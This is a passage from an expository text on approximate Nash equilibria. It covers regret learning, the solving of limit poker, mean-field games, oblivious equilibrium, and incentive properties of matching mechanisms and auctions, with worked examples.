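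The equilibrium describes the players' average play, and play itself need not settle down. If the players in matching pennies take turns switching to their best reply, they cycle through all four outcomes forever. After each full cycle, both have shown heads half the time and neither has any regret, but in every outcome one of them would gain by switching.

Poker researchers measure the quality of a strategy by its *exploitability*, the most that an opponent who knows the strategy could win from it per hand, averaged over the two seats at the table. If both players use the strategy, this is the average of what each could gain by deviating, so exploitability measures the same thing as ε. In January 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced in *Science* that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their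 program played against itself and reduced its regret at each of about 10¹³ decision points. Its exploitability was 0.000986 of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. With a big blind of $10, that is about one cent a hand.

"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" bases its target for ε on whether a person could notice the flaw in a lifetime of play. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, and would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of ending up behind through bad luck. An ε-equilibrium may lie far from an exact one, but this does little harm here because poker between two players is a zero-sum game. In such a game, a strategy from an ε-equilibrium guarantees a payoff within 2ε of what an exact equilibrium strategy guarantees, even if it plays individual hands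 quite differently.

This does not carry over to games in which interests partly coincide. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise, and that they alternate between both choosing a and both choosing b. Each earns 1.5 on average, while always choosing a would have earned 1, so neither has any regret. But each player's average strategy is to choose a and b with probability 1/2 each. If they play these strategies independently, their choices match only half the time and each earns 0.75 on average, while either could earn 1 by switching to a.

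No learning rule can fix this quickly for all games. When each player initially knows only their own payoffs, learning is a way of communicating them, so lower bounds on communication also limit learning. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that for some fixed ε, two players with N actions each must exchange almost N² bits to find an ε-equilibrium, nearly as much as sending a whole payoff table. For n players with two actions each, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that the number of bits grows exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the players may be far from their best replies. Unlike the bounds on computing time, these results do not depend on any conjecture.

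## Approximate equilibrium in mean-field games and market design

The hardness results in the previous section concern arbitrary games. When a game has many similar players, it is often easier to solve the continuum game and use its solution as an ε-equilibrium of the finite one. Theorems of this form are standard in two applied fields, mean-field game theory, which studies crowds that move over time, and market design, the branch of economics that writes the rules for auctions, school admissions and similar markets.

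### A player against a moving crowd

Schmeidler's players choose once, whereas each player in a mean-field game has a state, such as a position or a stock of goods, which changes over time with the player's decisions and with random shocks. A player's costs depend on the distribution of everyone else's states at each moment. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed the theory in engineering, and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions did so independently in mathematics. The name comes from physics, where a "mean field" replaces the separate pulls of many particles with their average.

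The method of Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, has four steps:

1. Guess how the distribution of states will develop from the first moment to the last.
2. Treat this path as given and solve one player's control problem. The answer is a rule that tells the player what to do at each time in each state.
3. Work out the path that results if everybody follows the rule. If it matches the guess, the rule and the path form a mean-field equilibrium. If not, try another guess.
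4. Give the rule to each of the N players in the real game.

Suppose N boats start at points along a straight coast, drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each captain knows only their own starting point and wants to finish near the rest of the fleet. A captain is penalized a²/2 for moving a distance a and (y − m)²/2 for finishing at y, where m is the fleet's average final position.

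A captain who takes m as given does best to move halfway towards it. The average final position is then m/2, because the average start is 0. This equals m only if m is 0, so in the mean-field equilibrium every boat moves halfway to 0. Repeatedly guessing m and using the resulting average as the next guess converges to this answer, since each round halves the error. Huang and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists whenever the feedback is weak enough for errors to shrink in this way.

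In a real fleet of N boats, a captain's own boat is part of the average, so moving halfway to 0 is not quite optimal. A captain who starts at a distance x from 0 can reduce their cost by about x²/(4N²) by moving slightly less. For x = 1, the reduction is 0.0025 with ten boats and 0.000025 with a hundred, compared with a cost of roughly 0.24.

### The ε theorem and its rate

Huang and colleagues prove that in the N-player game no player can lower their cost by more than a constant times 1/√N, plus a term for any mismatch between the actual mix of player types and the model's mix. They assume independent starting states and shocks, finitely many types, controls in a bounded interval, and movements, costs and an equilibrium rule that all change at a bounded rate. Each player needs to observe only their own state.

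The theorem covers only deviations that also depend on the player's own state alone. Huang and colleagues prove that the gain also vanishes for a player who can observe everyone, but their proof needs a further restriction on how the crowd enters the costs and movements. In the boat example, a captain who sees where the others started knows that their average is not exactly 0, and can gain 0.0075 with ten boats and 0.00064 with a hundred, the latter being 25 times the gain without this information. The fleet's average typically differs from 0 by an amount of order 1/√N, and because the cost grows with the square of the distance from the fleet, the gain is of order 1/N. If the cost were proportional to the distance, the gain could be of order 1/√N.

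Theorems of this form are still appearing. *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction* (2026) has one for people who decide when to stop gathering information, with ε = C/√(N − 1). The error ε shrinks faster in smoother games. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) has ε of order 1/N² for traders who respond to announced changes in a stock index, as in the first calculation for the boats, provided the average of the traders' beliefs is close enough to its limit.

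Most of these theorems bound a player's average gain, where the average includes the random starting state. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, point out that a small average does not rule out a large gain for some player. A captain who starts at a distance N from the centre can gain about 1/4 however large the fleet is, though this is a tiny share of the captain's cost. Djete and Touzi prove a bound that holds for all players at once except those who start beyond a distance that grows with the population. They call the result an "(ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium", where δ sets this distance, not the fraction of players who may make large mistakes.

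### Where approximate equilibria can converge

The ε theorem starts from the limit game and derives results about finite ones. Lacker's *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games* (2014) proves that, as the number of players grows and ε shrinks to zero, every limit of ε-equilibria is a "weak" solution of the mean-field game, and every weak solution is such a limit. Only the average of the players' ε has to vanish, so a few players may be far from their best replies.

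In an ordinary solution with independent shocks, the crowd's path is certain, but in a weak solution it can be random. Suppose everyone wants to end the day with the majority, on either the left or the right. In a finite crowd, people can wait in the middle until noon, see which side is slightly ahead by chance, and follow it. As the crowd grows, the lead shrinks towards nothing, but people can still follow it, so the crowd remains equally likely to end on either side. Waiting in the middle is a good reply only when the crowd's destination is uncertain, so the outcome is not just a lottery over ordinary solutions. *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* (2014) also treats weak solutions as strictly more general than such lotteries, and as the reason a complete description of the limits is possible.

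Lacker's result gives no rate of convergence, and its approximate equilibria may require players to follow complicated plans that depend on every player's shocks. It also assumes that players do not react to one another's states. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker 2018) extends the first half of the result to exact equilibria in which players do react.

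### When the bound is too weak to use

The constant in front of 1/√N can be very large. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, calculate it for games with H periods in which the crowd affects both the players' rewards and their movements. Let L be the factor by which a small difference in the crowd's distribution can grow from one period to the next. If L is above 1, the bound on ε grows roughly as H²·Lᴴ/√N.

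They also show that this growth sometimes occurs. In their example, half the crowd should be on the left and half on the right in every second period, and the only mean-field equilibrium is for everyone to choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin. A finite crowd rarely splits exactly evenly. The initial imbalance, as a share of the crowd, is of order 1/√N, and it grows about fivefold every two periods. With a million players, it starts near 0.001 and is as large as the crowd itself after about nine periods, or about thirteen with a billion players. From then on, a player can gain an amount proportional to H by abandoning the mean-field rule. To prevent this, N must grow at least in proportion to 2ᴴ, which is about a billion for 30 periods.

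Infinite-horizon games with discounting have the same problem. For a discount factor γ, Yardim and colleagues construct games with N players in which the gain from deviating falls no faster than N to the power −log₂(1/γ). With γ = 0.99 the exponent is −0.0145, so multiplying the number of players by a million reduces this lower bound by less than a fifth.

A third difficulty is the number of dimensions d of a player's state. Yardim and colleagues list a 2013 theorem by François Delarue and René Carmona (not the Carmona of the earlier sections) in which ε shrinks as N^(−1/(d+4)). Ignoring constants, reducing ε to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many players when d is 1 and 10¹⁴ times as many when d is 10. The mean-field game can also be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding its equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, like finding an equilibrium of an ordinary game.

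Recent theorems avoid the exponential growth by assuming it away or by finding games where it does not occur. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves its ε theorem for games in which the crowd affects rewards but not movements, so an imbalance cannot compound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) lets the crowd affect movements but requires that its influence, multiplied by the number of periods, stay below a constant, so longer games allow only weaker interactions. *Long-time and large-population limits of displacement monotone linear-quadratic Nash systems* (2026) proves that the finite game's solution converges equally well over any length of time. The result covers games with linear movements and quadratic costs, under a strong convexity condition on how costs depend on everyone's positions.

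An ε theorem alone therefore does not justify using a mean-field solution for a particular crowd. One also needs to know how strongly small imbalances grow and for how long.

### Industries with many firms

Economists who study industries developed a similar method. In a typical model, firms invest to improve the quality of their products, and firms enter and leave the industry. In an exact equilibrium, each firm's investment depends on the quality of every rival. With 50 firms and 20 quality levels, the industry can be in more than 10¹⁶ states, and a strategy must specify what the firm does in each one.

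Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy proposed *oblivious equilibrium* as a substitute. Each firm bases its investment only on its own quality and the industry's long-run average condition, so its strategy is a list of 20 numbers. They proved that such strategies become nearly optimal as the market grows if the industry satisfies a "light-tail" condition, which roughly means that a few giant firms do not dominate it. Without this condition, the ups and downs of the giants might not average out, however many small firms there were.

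A long-run average is little help if conditions keep changing, as when firms compete on price over a limited time while each sells off its own stock. Yang (2015) mentions this example in *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* and uses a nonatomic game with several periods, a type that Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal had studied. With a continuum of firms, the distribution of stocks in one period fully determines the distribution in the next. An equilibrium is then a rule for each period that gives a firm's price, or a lottery over prices, as a function of its own stock.

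Yang proves that firms in a large finite market can use these rules and earn nearly equilibrium payoffs on average, whether they see all, some or none of their rivals' stocks. The logic is the same as in mean-field games, except that time moves in steps and a player's payoff can depend on others' actions as well as their states. Yang does not calculate how many firms are enough, but reports that simulations of a related pricing problem suggested "in the tens". *Analysis of Markovian Competitive Situations using Nonatomic Games* (Yang, 2016) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and uses it to show why long-run equilibria also work in large finite markets.

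### Matching students and colleges

Market designers want participants to report their true preferences because the quality of a mechanism's outcome depends on the accuracy of its information. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting truthfully is a best reply whatever the others report. Few useful mechanisms are strategy-proof for every participant. In a large market, however, truthful reporting is often nearly optimal because one report has little effect on prices or admission thresholds. Price-taking is nearly optimal in a large exchange economy for the same reason.

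In the student-optimal stable mechanism, students apply to colleges in order of preference. Each college provisionally keeps its favourite applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next college on their lists. Colleges can gain by lying about their preferences, although students never can. Suppose colleges A and B have one place each. Ann prefers A and Bob prefers B, while A prefers Bob and B prefers Ann. If everyone is truthful, both students get their first choice. If A instead declares Ann unacceptable, she applies to B, which drops Bob. He then applies to A, which gets the student it prefers.

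This works only if the chain of rejections leads back to A. In a large market the chain will probably end first, when a rejected student finds a college with a vacancy. If each rejected student applies next to one of 1,000 colleges at random, and a quarter of the colleges have vacancies, the chance that the chain reaches A before a vacancy is about 1 in 250.

Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume, among other conditions, that students list a limited number of colleges even as the market grows. The fraction of participants who could gain by lying when the others are truthful then tends to zero, though a few colleges might always be able to gain a lot. With an additional condition, which in effect ensures enough vacancies at popular colleges, truth-telling by everyone is an ε-equilibrium.

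*Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* finds that when students tend to like the same schools, the standard mechanisms are either inefficient or unstable, even in very large markets. It proposes a variant of the application procedure above that is nearly efficient, stable and proof against manipulation in large markets.

### A small auction worked by hand

Two identical units are for sale to four buyers, who each want one. The two highest bidders win, and both pay the lower of the two winning bids. The buyers' values are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Suppose three buyers bid their true values, and the fourth has value v and bids b.

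- With probability b³, all three others bid below b. The fourth buyer wins and pays the highest of their bids, which is 3b/4 on average.
- With probability 3b²(1 − b), exactly one of the others bids above b. The fourth buyer wins and pays b.
- Otherwise the fourth buyer loses and pays nothing.

The expected profit is b³(v − 3b/4) + 3b²(1 − b)(v − b), which is largest at b = 2v/3. A buyer with a value of 0.9 should therefore bid 0.6 instead of 0.9, which raises the expected profit from 0.164 to 0.227. The gain comes from the second case, where the buyer's own bid sets the price.

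With n buyers and k units, the same calculation gives a best bid of v(n − k)/(n − k + 1). For 100 buyers and 50 units, this is only 2 per cent below the true value. If every winner instead pays their own bid, a truthful buyer earns nothing, and the best bid is far below the true value. The table shows how much a buyer can gain by shading their bid when everyone else is truthful.

| Market | One price for all, value 0.5 | One price for all, value 0.9 | Pay your own bid, value 0.9 |
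|---|---|---|---|
| 4 buyers, 2 units | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| 100 buyers, 50 units | 0.0004 | practically 0 | 0.30 |

As the market grows, the gain from bidding below one's value disappears if all winners pay a single price, but increases towards 0.4 if they pay their own bids. In a large market a bid just above 0.5 is almost sure to win, so a buyer with a value of 0.9 does better to bid that than to bid 0.9.

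### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this contrast into a criterion for market design. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, in a large enough market, truth-telling gives a payoff within any given ε of the best report's payoff. This must hold whenever the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance of occurring. The single-price auction meets this criterion, but the pay-your-own-bid auction does not.

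A mechanism passes if it is *envy-free*, meaning that no participant would prefer the outcome of someone who made a different report. In the single-price auction, all winners pay the same price, so no participant envies another. In the other auction, a buyer who bid 0.9 envies a winner who bid 0.51.

To see why envy-freeness is enough, suppose each of the others reports one of two types, with equal probability. A participant who lies gets the other type's outcome, which by envy-freeness is no better for them than the truthful outcome when the counts of each reported type are the same. The only other effect of the lie is to change the counts by one. With 100 others, this shifts the probabilities of the counts by 8 per cent in total, so the lie can gain at most 8 per cent of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. With 10,000 others the limit is 0.8 per cent. In general, Azevedo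 and Budish show that the gain shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. If participants can envy one another only because of a tie-breaking lottery, as in many school admission systems, the guaranteed rate is slower, close to n^(−1/4). These are worst-case figures, and in the single-price auction above the gain falls much faster, roughly as n^(−3/2).

Azevedo and Budish also place the Boston mechanism, once a common way of assigning school places, among those that fail. Each school first admits students who ranked it first. Suppose a student values school A at 1, school B at 0.8 and any other school at 0. If A has room for half of those who rank it first, and B has room for everyone who ranks it first but fills up in that round, ranking honestly is worth 0.5 on average and ranking B first is worth 0.8. The odds depend only on the ratio of applicants to places, so they are the same with a hundred students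 as with a hundred thousand.

Azevedo and Budish's criterion lies between two older ones. The stricter one requires truth-telling to be nearly optimal whatever the others report. The single-price auction fails it however many buyers there are. If 49 of the others bid 1 and the remaining 50 bid 0, a buyer with a value of 0.9 can win the last unit for almost nothing by bidding low, instead of paying 0.9. Independent bids would almost never fall into this pattern, so the auction still meets Azevedo and Budish's criterion. The weaker one requires truth-telling to be nearly optimal only against the distribution of reports that arises in equilibrium. It is less reassuring, because participants may misjudge what the others will report.
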